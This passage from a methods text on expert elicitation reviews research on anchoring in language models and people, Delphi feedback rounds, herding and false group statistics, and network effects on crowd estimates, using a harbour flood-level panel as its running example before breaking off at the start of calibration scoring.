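Those models are now old, and a single percentage hides how much anchoring varies between questions. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on real general-knowledge quantities and on invented ones, such as facts about commodities that don't exist. On real quantities the anchoring index was exactly zero. On invented ones the model came close to repeating the anchor, which Bose points out could be rational, since the anchor was the only information available. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a related result by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models resisted anchors when they were confident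 and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not their answers were right.

A model that is unaffected by anchors when the facts are known may still copy them on the questions put to expert panels, whose answers nobody knows. Testing a model on almanac questions before using it in elicitation could therefore give false reassurance.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, offers a better test design, in which one prompt presents a number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and another presents the same number as a figure from a reliable source. A sensible judge may move towards the reliable figure but should ignore the random one. Operators could run this test on their own prompts. It is easier to run on models than on people, because a model called afresh doesn't remember the previous version of the question.

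Jhang also tested a machine version of asking for a range, in which the model gives five estimates and a weight for each. This format did not generally improve results across several biases and recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only 11 of 45 preregistered tests confirmed the predicted direction, and the only effect large enough to matter by the study's own threshold was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Question formats that help people a little should therefore be tested before they are used in prompts.

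A model can also anchor on its own earlier answer. In *DERELAB* (2026), models made a prediction and then received more information over several turns. When the right answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first prediction in 43% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 48%, while GPT-5-mini and Gemma-4-31B did so in 5% or fewer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) reports that models grew more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it. An interviewing model that keeps a running summary could therefore stick to its first impression of a respondent.

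### Drafts and summaries that people see first

AI text can anchor people without containing a number. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side wrote posts that leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. The assistant made suggestions while people were still writing, so the experiment didn't test whether people who had already written down a view would have been influenced less.

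More recent evidence is less direct. The review of Consult's pre-filled tags, described earlier, hints at anchoring but had no blank-form group for comparison.

Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, show why giving everyone the same draft is risky. They had 600 people, in groups of four, estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds, on a scale from 50 to 250. Each person saw a thermometer and, from the second round, the others' previous estimates. In some groups the software altered those estimates separately for each viewer. In others it altered an estimate before storing it, so that several people saw the same wrong number. The alterations were never larger than 5 units, yet groups with shared errors spent more rounds tightly clustered around a wrong value. The errors did more damage because they were shared,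 not because people in those groups followed their peers more closely.

If an AI summary misstates the case for the barrier and goes to every resident before they answer, the mistake resembles a shared error. This comparison is an inference, since the participants saw altered estimates, not AI prose. The influence of a group's answers, including its median, is also a separate problem from a bad draft. Salahshour and colleagues gave GPT agents the same task, and the agents became less confident but did not show the human susceptibility to shared errors. Testing a consultation on simulated residents could therefore miss a problem that real residents would have.

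### An order for an AI interviewer

These results support the following order for an AI interviewer, although none of the studies above tested the whole sequence. The interviewer first describes the barrier neutrally, asks an open question in private, and saves the reply before showing any estimate, other people's views or suggested wording. If the question is about a quantity, it uses the four steps. The wording of these opening questions should be fixed in advance, because a model that improvises them may mention a number to some residents and not others.

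The next questions should follow up only on what the person has already mentioned. "You said the barrier would spoil the harbour. In what way?" is neutral, but "Are you also worried about the cost?" introduces a new concern that would be included in a later count. The model writing the follow-ups should not have the official estimate or other residents' answers in its prompt, because they could influence its questions. For quantities, the interviewer can ask people to suppose that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which the average of two estimates made this way was more accurate than the average of two made without that instruction. The system should therefore keep both answers rather than replace the first with the second.

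The interviewer should show a summary, a draft statement or other people's views only after that. It should write the summary from the full transcript rather than extend a running draft, and display the person's own words beside it. Corrections help catch mistakes, but acceptance is weak evidence that the summary is right, because a tired respondent may click "yes" to any fluent summary. An operator can measure this by giving a small random group of consenting testers a summary with one deliberate error and counting how many correct it. If most don't, the system should treat the saved first answers, rather than the approved summaries, as the record of what people think.

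## Running anonymous feedback rounds

After saving everyone's first answer, the facilitator can let the panel members learn from one another. Suppose seven experts privately estimate the highest water level at the harbour gauge over the next 30 years, and answer 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.6 and 6.5 metres. In a Delphi, the facilitator sends all seven the median, 4.8, and the quartiles, 4.4 and 5.6, which mark off the middle half of the answers, without revealing who gave which answer. Each expert then answers again, alone. If the lowest and the highest move to the nearest quartile and the rest stay where they are, the range shrinks from 2.3 metres to 1.2, but the median is still 4.8. The median can change if an expert crosses it. For instance, the expert at 4.6 might think again about an old storm surge and go up to 5.0, which would raise the median to 5.0.

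The facilitator can repeat the feedback rounds for as long as the panel is willing. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes rounds that continue until answers change little or not at all. *Delphi with feedback of rationales* (Belton, Wright and colleagues) notes that a panel may finish in either consensus or stable disagreement. Members' final answers usually count equally in the panel's estimate.

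Dalkey gave a reason for each of Delphi's rules. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of dominant people, since he saw very little correlation between how much someone talks and how much they know. Controlled feedback is meant to cut out what he called noise, which is talk that appears to be about the problem but serves the interests of the speaker or the group. The facilitator computes the group's answer from every member's final opinion, so the group can finish without anyone having to give in. His RAND colleague Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, hoped the method would also reduce specious persuasion, people's reluctance to abandon a view they have stated in public, and the bandwagon effect.

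Delphi can only partly prevent the bandwagon effect, because everyone can see from the median where the majority stands. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from research in social psychology that some pressure towards consensus remains despite anonymity. If the facilitator also passes on how confident people are, panel members may treat confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. Anonymity also withholds information that panel members often want about one another to put the answers in context (Khodyakov, 2023). An estimate of 6.5 metres would deserve more attention if it came from the engineer who maintains the gauge.

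### Dalkey's experiments

Dalkey ran his main tests at RAND in 1968, when, by his rough guess, organisations had recently finished, were running or were planning well over a hundred Delphi studies. He paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to estimate them. Most groups had 11 to 30 members and answered 20 questions. Between rounds they normally saw only the median and quartiles of their group's answers.

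The table shows how often the group's median moved closer to the true answer or further from it.

| What happened between the two estimates | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median and quartiles shown (11 groups combined) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Nothing shown, 24 hours' wait | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Nothing shown, half an hour's wait | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Discussion in twos and threes, after an earlier round of feedback | 9 | 3 | 8 |

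Of the 140 medians that changed after feedback, 64% improved. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a hundred times, and none of the 11 groups had more medians get worse than improve. But the gains in accuracy were small, and on 131 of the 220 questions the extra round made no difference or made the median less accurate.

Dalkey concluded from the second and third rows that revising estimates without feedback doesn't help, but his figures are less clear-cut. After both groups received feedback and completed a third round, one improved on 9 questions and worsened on 5, while the other improved on 6 and worsened on 6. Later experiments on revising without feedback had conflicting results. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996) found that people who forecast economic and political events became more accurate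 over the rounds even when they saw no feedback. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) found no improvement on any of 16 general-knowledge questions when students re-estimated alone.

Dalkey compared Delphi with meetings by dividing ten graduate students working as summer consultants at RAND into two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by questionnaire, over four rounds, and ten by discussion. The discussions were more orderly than most committee meetings. A randomly chosen leader had the group list everything it knew, work out the answer in several ways, judge which way was soundest and then try to agree. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answer on 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so this result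 alone is weak evidence.

Dalkey also relied on a dissertation by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups did better on 13 of them, and groups that could work however they liked did better on 2. The teams then discussed a few of the indices face to face. The Delphi teams' forecasts got worse in 7 of 9 cases, while the other teams' forecasts improved in 6 of 9. Dalkey took this as a sign that discussion usually makes estimates worse. But the numbers are small, and they could equally well mean that a meeting helps people who have not yet pooled what they know but does little for those who have.

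### The pull of the median

In the gauge example, the range nearly halved without any change in the median, so convergence alone can't explain why Dalkey's medians improved. Dalkey divided the people answering each question into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be closer to the truth than the swingers'. When the swingers moved towards the middle of the group, they moved the group's average towards the holdouts' answers and so, usually, towards the right answer.

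Some algebra shows how strong this effect is. Let h be the share of holdouts, H their mean, S the swingers' mean and G the mean of the whole group, so that G = hH + (1 − h)S. If the swingers move a fraction k of the way from S to G, the new group mean is

G′ = hH + (1 − h)[S + k(G − S)] = G + hk(H − G)

The group's mean therefore moves a fraction hk of the way to the holdouts' mean. Suppose six experts hold out at a mean of 5 metres and four swingers start at a mean of 7, so the group's mean is 5.8. If the swingers move halfway towards it, the group's mean falls to 5.56. If the true level is 5 metres, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.56. But the movement doesn't depend on the true level, so if that is 7 metres, the error rises from 1.2 to 1.44. This feedback helps only when the holdouts know more than the swingers, which may not be true of a panel with one stubborn faction.

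Gürçay and colleagues proposed a similar rule for individuals. They asked each member of a group how many of the others would do worse on the question, and assumed that the person's revised estimate gives that share of the weight to their first estimate and the rest to the group's median. In a group of ten, someone who says eight would move a fifth of the way to the median, and someone who says two would move four-fifths.

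Dalkey noticed that convergence on the holdouts explained only part of the effect of feedback. If swingers had only converged on the holdouts, holdouts who began ahead of their group would have stayed ahead, yet the number of questions on which the whole group beat its holdouts rose from 94 to 125 after feedback. Some swingers had evidently moved past the middle in the right direction. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth tended to change their answers more. Dalkey described each person as pulled toward both the median and the true answer, and found the pull of the median much stronger. Seeing the summary may have prompted people to use knowledge they had left out of their first answer, but his data couldn't show how.

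In the first round of Dalkey's experiments, the average error of the group's median was roughly proportional to the spread of the answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After feedback, the spread shrank by more than the error did. If the spread halves while the error falls by only a tenth, for example, the error per unit of spread rises by 80%. Anyone who judges the estimate by how closely the experts agree will then trust it too much. Dalkey concluded that his groups had converged too far. Facilitators should therefore keep the first-round spread as a measure of the panel's uncertainty and treat the final spread with suspicion.

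Dalkey also found that when a group's first median was already very accurate, any change was likely to make it worse. A facilitator can't see the error but has two clues to it: the spread of first-round answers and the panel's average self-rated confidence, which was higher on questions the group got nearly right. Dalkey suggested that it might be better to skip the second round on questions that look good by such measures.

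### Facts and reasons as feedback

Dalkey wondered whether people would converge less if they had no exact median to aim at. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested this by telling each person what percentage of the group had given lower answers than theirs. This worked no better than giving them the median and quartiles. In a second variation, they added one relevant fact to the median and quartiles. This produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and people changed more of their answers.

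Written reasons had helped less in 1968. In one experiment, Dalkey asked everyone whose second answer lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers to explain it, and gave the group a summary of the explanations before the third round. A control group went through the same rounds without seeing any reasons. The reasons did not make the estimates more accurate. The questionnaire groups that he compared with meetings had also exchanged reasons, and their answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that. Dalkey thought that adding more opinions would soon stop helping but that hard information might be different, and the 1970 result fits that view.

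Later experiments, two of which Gürçay and colleagues cite, were more favorable to sharing reasons. In 1974 Best found that a Delphi group that saw statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that saw only statistics. In 2005 Rowe, Wright and McColl found that either kind of feedback was better than none.

Their own experiment used 16 questions, such as the share of Americans who own a pet and the height of the tallest building. Students sat in cubicles and first answered alone. In two of the three conditions, groups of eight to ten then saw a table of everyone's estimates and confidence ratings and had 90 seconds to type their reasons to one another before answering again in private. Second estimates were significantly more accurate than first ones on 12 questions, whether the students earned money for their own accuracy or for the group's. That is a much better record than Dalkey's,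 but it measures individuals' estimates, which the earlier identity shows can improve just because people move towards each other. The students also saw the numbers and the reasons together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Bolger and colleagues asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. Each person then saw between 6 and 18 answers, with reasons, that other people had given earlier. The researchers chose these so that two-thirds always contradicted the person's own answer. People who were right therefore saw as much opposition as people who were wrong, so the majority was no guide to the truth, and participants could improve their answers only by telling good reasons from bad ones. They changed little more than one answer in ten, and the changes for the worse roughly cancelled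 out the changes for the better. People were probably more reluctant to change because they couldn't revise a yes-or-no answer partway. But on one question the reasons persuaded many people to abandon a correct forecast, a warning that persuasive reasons are not always sound.

Experts in a live exercise may not do much better at judging reasons. In *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds*, Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016) studied a panel on agricultural and forest policy whose members saw both numbers and arguments. They found that changes of opinion followed the majority's position. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe think a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and the minority's view has some protection. A simple way to protect it would be to show the panel each distinct argument once, however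 many people made it.

These results are easier to reconcile if the value of a reason depends on whether it contains something the others didn't know. Flood experts learn nothing from "storms are getting worse", but they can check and use a fact like "the surge reached 5.1 metres at the next harbour along the coast". An aggregation system that runs feedback rounds could pick out the checkable facts from people's written reasons, verify them, and send them to everyone. This is an inference from experiments on people, and it is risky because any fact the system got wrong would reach the whole panel at once.

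Long lists of reasons do not seem to be very burdensome to read. Belton and colleagues asked 252 participants in an experiment of the same design how much effort the task took. The median workload score was 53 out of 100, about the same as for other computer tasks, and it did not rise significantly with group size. In the largest groups, of 19, but not in smaller ones, people who read varied arguments reported a noticeably heavier load than people who read the same argument in different words. A real panel with long questionnaires could still tire sooner than these participants did.

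### The record up to 1999, and Sackman's objections

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, collected the experiments that had compared Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi was more accurate than statistical groups in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and equally accurate in 2. In a statistical group, members answer once without feedback and the analyst averages their answers. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and equally accurate in 2. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

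The count clearly favours Delphi, but it gives small and large studies equal weight and doesn't show how much accuracy the extra rounds added. The size of that gain matters when the alternative is to average the first answers, which needs no further rounds. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, a study of real sales forecasts by established work groups, Delphi's first round already produced one of the two largest improvements.

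In 1974 Sackman assessed about 150 Delphi studies against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He wrote that expert and lay panels often gave indistinguishable answers, and that facilitators had no repeatable method for choosing experts. He also criticized vague questions that produced ambiguous results and panel members' snap judgments on complicated issues. He attributed what facilitators presented as consensus to group suggestion. He wanted companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles, though he acknowledged that he had not proved most of its results wrong. Several years later *Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, a review for educators, still described the method's validity as unestablished.

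Rowe and Wright's tally answers part of this criticism. Where researchers could check the answers, Delphi mostly did better than averaging, so "unvalidated" is now too strong. But the tally comes from experiments, so it doesn't answer Sackman's complaint about practice, which was mainly about forecasts that nobody ever compared with events. Rowe and Wright argue in Delphi's defence that laboratory versions differ from the original idea, often with little attention to how expert the panel is or what feedback it gets, and that a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better. They may be right, but hardly anyone had carried out such studies. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that validation studies are few and often fail to describe the conditions.

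One reason for the shortage is that these experiments need many participants. Each panel yields only one group estimate per question, so Bolger and colleagues calculate that a proper comparison of five-member and nine-member panels would take 120 panels and 840 people. Two older experiments on panel size had at most seven groups of each size, too few to detect even a large difference. Bolger and colleagues instead showed people answers collected earlier, which reduces the number needed to about 120 people, plus those who supply the answers. However, the people who supplied the answers can't respond to the participants.

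### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is the main alternative for facilitators who think silent rounds waste information that experts could share. Each expert makes a private estimate, discusses it with the group, and then makes a second private estimate. The facilitator opens the discussion by showing everyone's first estimates side by side without names. The experts discuss why their estimates differ, but they don't have to agree.

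Letting experts talk before they make a second, private estimate gives up part of Delphi's anonymity, since they hear one another even if the numbers have no names attached. In return, they can ask questions. If one flood expert has included wave height in the water level and another hasn't, a minute's conversation will reveal it, while a median would combine estimates of two different quantities. Keeping the second estimate private limits the damage a forceful speaker can do, because experts who kept quiet in the discussion can still ignore that speaker.

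Two of the experiments above used nearly the same order of steps, but with students and no trained facilitator. Gürçay and colleagues' students gave private estimates, discussed them and re-estimated privately, and improved on three-quarters of the questions. The students in the last row of Dalkey's table also re-estimated privately after talking, but their group's median improved on 9 questions and worsened on 8. This gap is probably partly due to scoring, since Dalkey scored the group's median and Gürçay and colleagues scored individuals. Dalkey's students had also seen the median of all 23 participants before they talked in twos and threes, so they had less left to learn.

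On this evidence, discussion reliably improves individual members' estimates, but its benefit to the pooled estimate is less certain. IDEA seems the better choice when experts hold different evidence or may read the question differently. Delphi seems safer when some panel members report to others on the panel.

### When agreement ends the rounds

Most published Delphi studies are recent, and most are in medicine, which uses the method differently from Dalkey. Of the articles in Khodyakov's review, almost half date from the 2010s and about a third from between 2020 and mid-2022. Medical journals published nearly two-thirds of them. In a typical medical Delphi, clinicians rate statements such as "every patient with this condition should have a yearly scan". The organisers declare consensus on a statement once a chosen share of the panel agrees, often 70% or 80%, and send the remaining statements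 back for another round.

Reaching the threshold shows that the panel agrees, but not that it is right, because the procedure never compares the statement with an outcome. Suppose 13 of 20 clinicians support the yearly scan in the first round. After the panel sees this majority, three of the others switch to supporting it, and the statement passes at 80%. The count is the same whether those three learned something from the arguments or just gave in. An ordinary Delphi can't distinguish between these explanations, but experiments that show people a false majority can.

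Repeated rounds also give a statement several chances to pass. If each of 20 panel members has a 70% chance of supporting a statement whenever they see it, the chance that at least 16 support it in any one round is about 24%. If their answers varied independently between rounds, the chance of reaching 16 at least once in three rounds would be about 56%, even though nobody's underlying opinion had changed. Real people mostly repeat their earlier answers, so the true figure would lie somewhere between the two. Dropout also makes a statement more likely to pass. Belton and colleagues cite evidence that when many people leave a Delphi, dissenters are more likely to be among them.

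Khodyakov mentions a common argument for the method, that a consensus of experts is more reliable than the opinion of one. A plain average of the first-round answers is already more reliable than one expert's opinion, so the argument does not show that the later rounds, or the agreement they produce, add any reliability.

Agreement can still be worth having for its own sake. If hospitals have to choose a common set of outcomes to record in clinical trials, a list that most of them will use may be more useful than a slightly better one that they ignore. The organisers should then describe the result as an agreement, without claiming that it is accurate. A factual claim, such as that yearly scans reduce deaths, needs evidence from patients, even if 80% of clinicians support it.

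The same applies to an aggregation system that keeps redrafting and asking again until its panel approves. The operator can remove the extra chances to win approval by fixing the number of rounds in advance, and Dalkey's results give little reason to go beyond two. Publishing the first answers beside the last ones would let readers see how much of the agreement existed before anyone saw the majority's answer.

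## Preventing herding between rounds

Questions with known answers help a facilitator tell learning from herding, because they show whether feedback reduced the group's error or only the spread of its answers.

Suppose five engineers estimate how many buildings a 4-metre flood would reach, and the true number is 100. The table shows three ways they could revise their answers.

| How they revise | Answers | Mean | Error of the mean | Range |
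|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 60, 80, 100, 120, 190 | 110 | 10 | 130 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the truth | 80, 90, 100, 110, 145 | 105 | 5 | 65 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 85, 95, 105, 115, 150 | 110 | 10 | 65 |
| The first four move halfway to the fifth | 125, 135, 145, 155, 190 | 150 | 50 | 65 |

Every revision halves the range and the standard deviation, but the error of the mean ends up at 5, 10 or 50, depending on what the engineers moved towards. In the last row, the true number is below every answer, so anyone who took the engineers' range as the range of plausible values would rule it out.

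### Less spread without less error

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of feedback in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006, estimating each answer five times. Between estimates, they saw either no feedback, the group's mean, or every member's estimates from all the earlier rounds, depending on the question. Students earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, so they gained nothing by agreeing with one another.

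Feedback brought the answers closer together but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured this, in effect, by counting the answers on each side of the true value and taking the smaller count. With 12 answers, that count is 6 when the truth is in the middle and 0 when it is outside them all. Feedback lowered the count by about one. Students who received feedback also gained more confidence in their answers than students who didn't.

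Lorenz and colleagues call the rise in confidence a psychological trap, because the group had become no more accurate. But the identity for group error given earlier implies that if the spread of answers shrinks while the group's error stays the same, the average member's error falls. Becker (2018) makes this point in the doctoral thesis *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* and cites a reanalysis by Farrell that confirmed it. The students therefore had some reason to trust their own answers more, though this gave a government relying on the group's average no reason to trust that average more.

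The group's error fell slightly, mainly when students saw the mean, but this seems to have been luck. A few enormous guesses had raised the mean far above most answers. For the population density of Switzerland, which is 184 people per square kilometre, the mean of the first answers was 2,644 and the median was 130. Since most students had guessed too low, seeing the mean moved them up towards the truth. On questions that most people overestimate, the same feedback would have moved them further from it.

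### Equal contacts and a single centre

In an article with the same title as the thesis, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported better results from larger groups. They put 1,040 people into 26 online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered alone, then twice saw the average of their contacts' answers and revised their own. In half of the groups, everyone had four contacts. In the other half, one randomly chosen person was connected to the other 39, who had no other contacts. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

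In the groups with equal contacts, the standard deviation fell by 43% and the error of the group's mean by about 10%. The mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. Revising alone did not significantly change the group's accuracy, so the improvement came from the exchange. As in Dalkey's experiments, though, the spread shrank much more than the error, and close agreement became a worse guide to accuracy.

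The mean improved because accurate people changed their answers less than inaccurate people did, even when both had started equally far from their contacts' average. The group's answers therefore moved towards those of its better-informed members, much as Dalkey's swingers had moved towards his holdouts. The mean improved more on questions where this tendency was stronger.

The groups with a single centre became neither more nor less accurate on average, because the effect of exchange depended on the central person's first answer. On 30 of 57 questions, that answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and exchange cut the error of the mean by 43% on average. On the other 27, exchange raised the error by about a fifth. The central person could help even when their answer was less accurate than the group's mean. If the other four engineers in the example move halfway to the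 one who said 80, the mean falls from 110 to 95, which is closer to the truth, although 80 was a worse estimate than 110.

Giving one person this much influence was therefore risky. The organisers could not have reduced the risk by picking someone who had done well on another kind of question, because the correlation between a person's errors on different kinds of question was below 0.05. The correlation may be higher for specialists answering questions from a single field.

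### When the first answers are skewed

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argue in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that its effect depends on how the first answers are distributed. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. In their model, one randomly placed person has extra influence ω, a number between 0 and 1:

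group's estimate = ω × central person's answer + (1 − ω) × mean of all first answers

If a few people guess far too high, they pull the mean up so much that the guess of a person chosen at random will probably be closer to the truth. Suppose the engineers had said 80, 90, 100, 110 and 1,120. Their mean is 300, which is 200 too high. With ω at one third, putting any of the first four at the centre lowers the estimate to between 227 and 237, so centralisation helps in four cases out of five.

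In the remaining case, however, the estimate rises to 573. The average error over the five possible centres is still exactly 200. A randomly chosen centre can make improvements more frequent, but it occasionally makes the estimate much worse and can never reduce the average error of the mean. In their model, Almaatouq and colleagues count how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that other measures could favour a different structure. A facilitator can avoid this risk by using the median, which is 100 in this example.

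In the experimental data, exchange tended to reduce a group's error when the first answers were heavily skewed and to increase it when they were closer to a bell curve. Almaatouq and colleagues count any exchange as more centralised than none, reasoning that persuasive or stubborn people gain influence even when everyone has the same contacts. Their result is therefore better evidence about when to give feedback than about who should be connected to whom, since it does not directly compare the two kinds of network that Becker and colleagues built.

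Part of the conflict between the earlier studies may come from how they scored the group. Almaatouq and colleagues used the ordinary mean, which improves when people with extreme guesses see the other answers and move towards them. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, so huge guesses had much less influence from the start and feedback had less to correct.

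Exchange can also fail when inaccurate people are the least willing to change their answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a version of Delphi in which the group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided. In Becker's simulations, too, the group's mean became less accurate when inaccurate people gave more weight to their own answers than accurate people did. A flood panel whose most confident members all rely on an outdated theory could become less accurate in this way, even if everyone has the same number of contacts.

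### An AI summary at the centre

The 39 outer members in each centralised group saw one person's answer on a screen laid out like the one that showed other groups an average of four people's answers. Nobody told them how many people the figure represented. An AI summary sent to a whole panel could have the same influence as that one person's answer. If it focuses on the reasons given by the engineer who said 190, the other four may revise their estimates as in the last row of the table, which would raise the mean to 150.

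This is an inference, because Becker and colleagues put a person's number at the centre, not a model's prose. A summary is also less arbitrary than a randomly chosen participant if it draws on everyone's answers. A summary that reported only the mean of 110 might bring the engineers' estimates closer together without changing their average. The danger comes from what the model adds, leaves out or stresses, because any distortion reaches the whole panel at once. In the temperature experiment by Salahshour and colleagues, described earlier, wrong numbers did more damage when several people saw the same ones.

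### False group statistics

Some researchers have falsified the summary shown to a panel to measure how readily its members follow it. Nelson (1977), in *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements*, gave 30 factual statements to two groups of 30 US Air Force officers studying for business degrees. Each group received false statistics about the panel's answers on a different half of the statements. The false statistics were highly successful at moving answers to the value Nelson wanted, and extra rounds strengthened the effect.

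Nelson ran a similar study on value judgments with other officers and again shifted their answers. That result is more worrying for a public consultation, because no later event could show that the apparent agreement was manufactured.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect much against herding. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a mathematics background to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. They had more than enough skill to give reasonable answers, but most still moved towards a false group answer. Here too, the effect grew over the rounds.

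Linstone and Turoff summarise related work by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) on choosing goals for urban planning. Participants moved towards what they saw as the consensus, at least temporarily, and less confident people moved only somewhat more than confident ones.

An invented statistic contains no information about the question, so people who move their estimates towards it can't be learning from the panel. Moving may still be reasonable, since they believe the figure is real and a real one would deserve some weight. The experiments show that feedback can make estimates converge even when it contains no information, but not how much weight people should give to a genuine median.

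Self-rated confidence is not a reliable warning sign either. It mostly rose over the rounds in Tolon's experiment, as it did in Zurich, but fell overall among Nelson's officers. A facilitator who waited for people to say they were unsure could miss the problem.

### Several reports from one source

Feedback can also mislead even when every figure in it is accurate, for instance if three of the five engineers took their estimates from the same flood map. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), participants read several reports that agreed with one another and drew either on different primary sources or all on the same one. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even immediately after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

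The participants apparently knew the right principle but didn't apply it. A panel member who sees "three of five say about 100" is even less likely to apply it, because the summary doesn't mention the map. An aggregation system makes this worse if it reduces many messages to a phrase like "most respondents believe" without checking where the belief came from. The common source could also be a chatbot that several people consulted before answering, and their wording and reasons might then differ enough to look independent.

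### Design choices and the evidence for them

**The first answers are worth keeping.** Dalkey's results favoured reporting the first-round spread, and the Zurich experiment gives another reason to keep it, since the truth was closer to the middle of the groups' answers without feedback than with it. Saving both rounds also shows who changed their answers. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to influence to correct a biased group, since exchange otherwise concentrates the answers more tightly around the wrong value. This makes sense if people who resist tend to know more, as they did in the experiments of Dalkey and of Becker and colleagues. On a tricky question, it could give extra influence to people who are confidently wrong.

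**Delaying and limiting feedback can help prevent herding.** A site that displays a running forecast from the start gets independent answers only from the earliest participants. The evidence on the number of rounds is mixed. Nelson and Tolon found that false statistics had more effect when repeated, which is a reason to stop early. But in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the tendency for inaccurate people to revise more was stronger at the second revision than at the first. A second revision may therefore be worthwhile if the operator has checked the feedback, but is harder to justify otherwise.

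Software can also limit feedback by showing each person the average of only a few other people's answers, as Becker and colleagues did in the groups where everyone had the same number of contacts. Becker's simulations suggest that this number makes little difference to the group's accuracy as long as it is the same for everyone. The likely benefit is that a wrong figure would at first reach only a few people instead of the whole panel. No experiment described here compared this arrangement with an AI summary.

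**Showing the range of answers as well as the average can help prevent herding.** Lorenz and colleagues found that the truth stayed closer to the middle of students' estimates when they saw everyone's answers than when they saw only the mean. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that people followed an average substantially more than a list of individual estimates. Following others less isn't always an advantage, because the others may be right. The study's model predicted that individuals would improve more after seeing an average, but in real groups of 12 they did not. A small panel therefore seems to lose little by seeing the full list. Thousands of respondents would need a chart of the distribution instead, which may not have the same effect.

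The system can ask for each person's main source along with their first answer, then group the feedback by source, for example "three estimates of about 100, all from the same flood map". The summary itself has to show this grouping. A general warning about shared sources would probably do little, since participants in Yousif and colleagues' study ignored the difference between shared and independent sources just after agreeing that it mattered. People who used the same map may still have read it differently, so the system should keep their answers separate and show the shared source.

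Both Lorenz and colleagues and Becker and colleagues needed groups that revised without feedback to show what feedback had changed. An operator with thousands of participants can do the same by withholding the summary from a random tenth of them until they have answered twice. If the participants who saw the summary converge much more than those who didn't, but do no better on questions with known answers, the summary is producing agreement without improving the group's estimate. A panel of ten is too small to divide, so its facilitator has to rely on the known-answer questions alone.

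## Scoring how well people judge their own uncertainty

Questions with known answers can also show whether panel members' confidence is justified. Suppose a hydrologist gives 3.9, 4.5 and 5.6 metres as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for next winter's highest water level at the harbour gauge. She is giving a 5% chance that the level will be below 3.9 metres, 45% that it will be between 3.9 and 4.5, 45% that it will be between 4.5 and 5.6, and 5% that it will be above 5.6. One winter can't show that these probabilities were wrong. But if she answers 20 such questions and her probabilities are well calibrated, about one true value should fall below her 5% quantile, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above her 95% quantile.

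### Cooke's statistical accuracy

Cooke's score measures how far the results depart from that pattern. Let p be the expected proportions (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and s the proportions of true values that actually fell in each interval. The relative information of s with respect to p is

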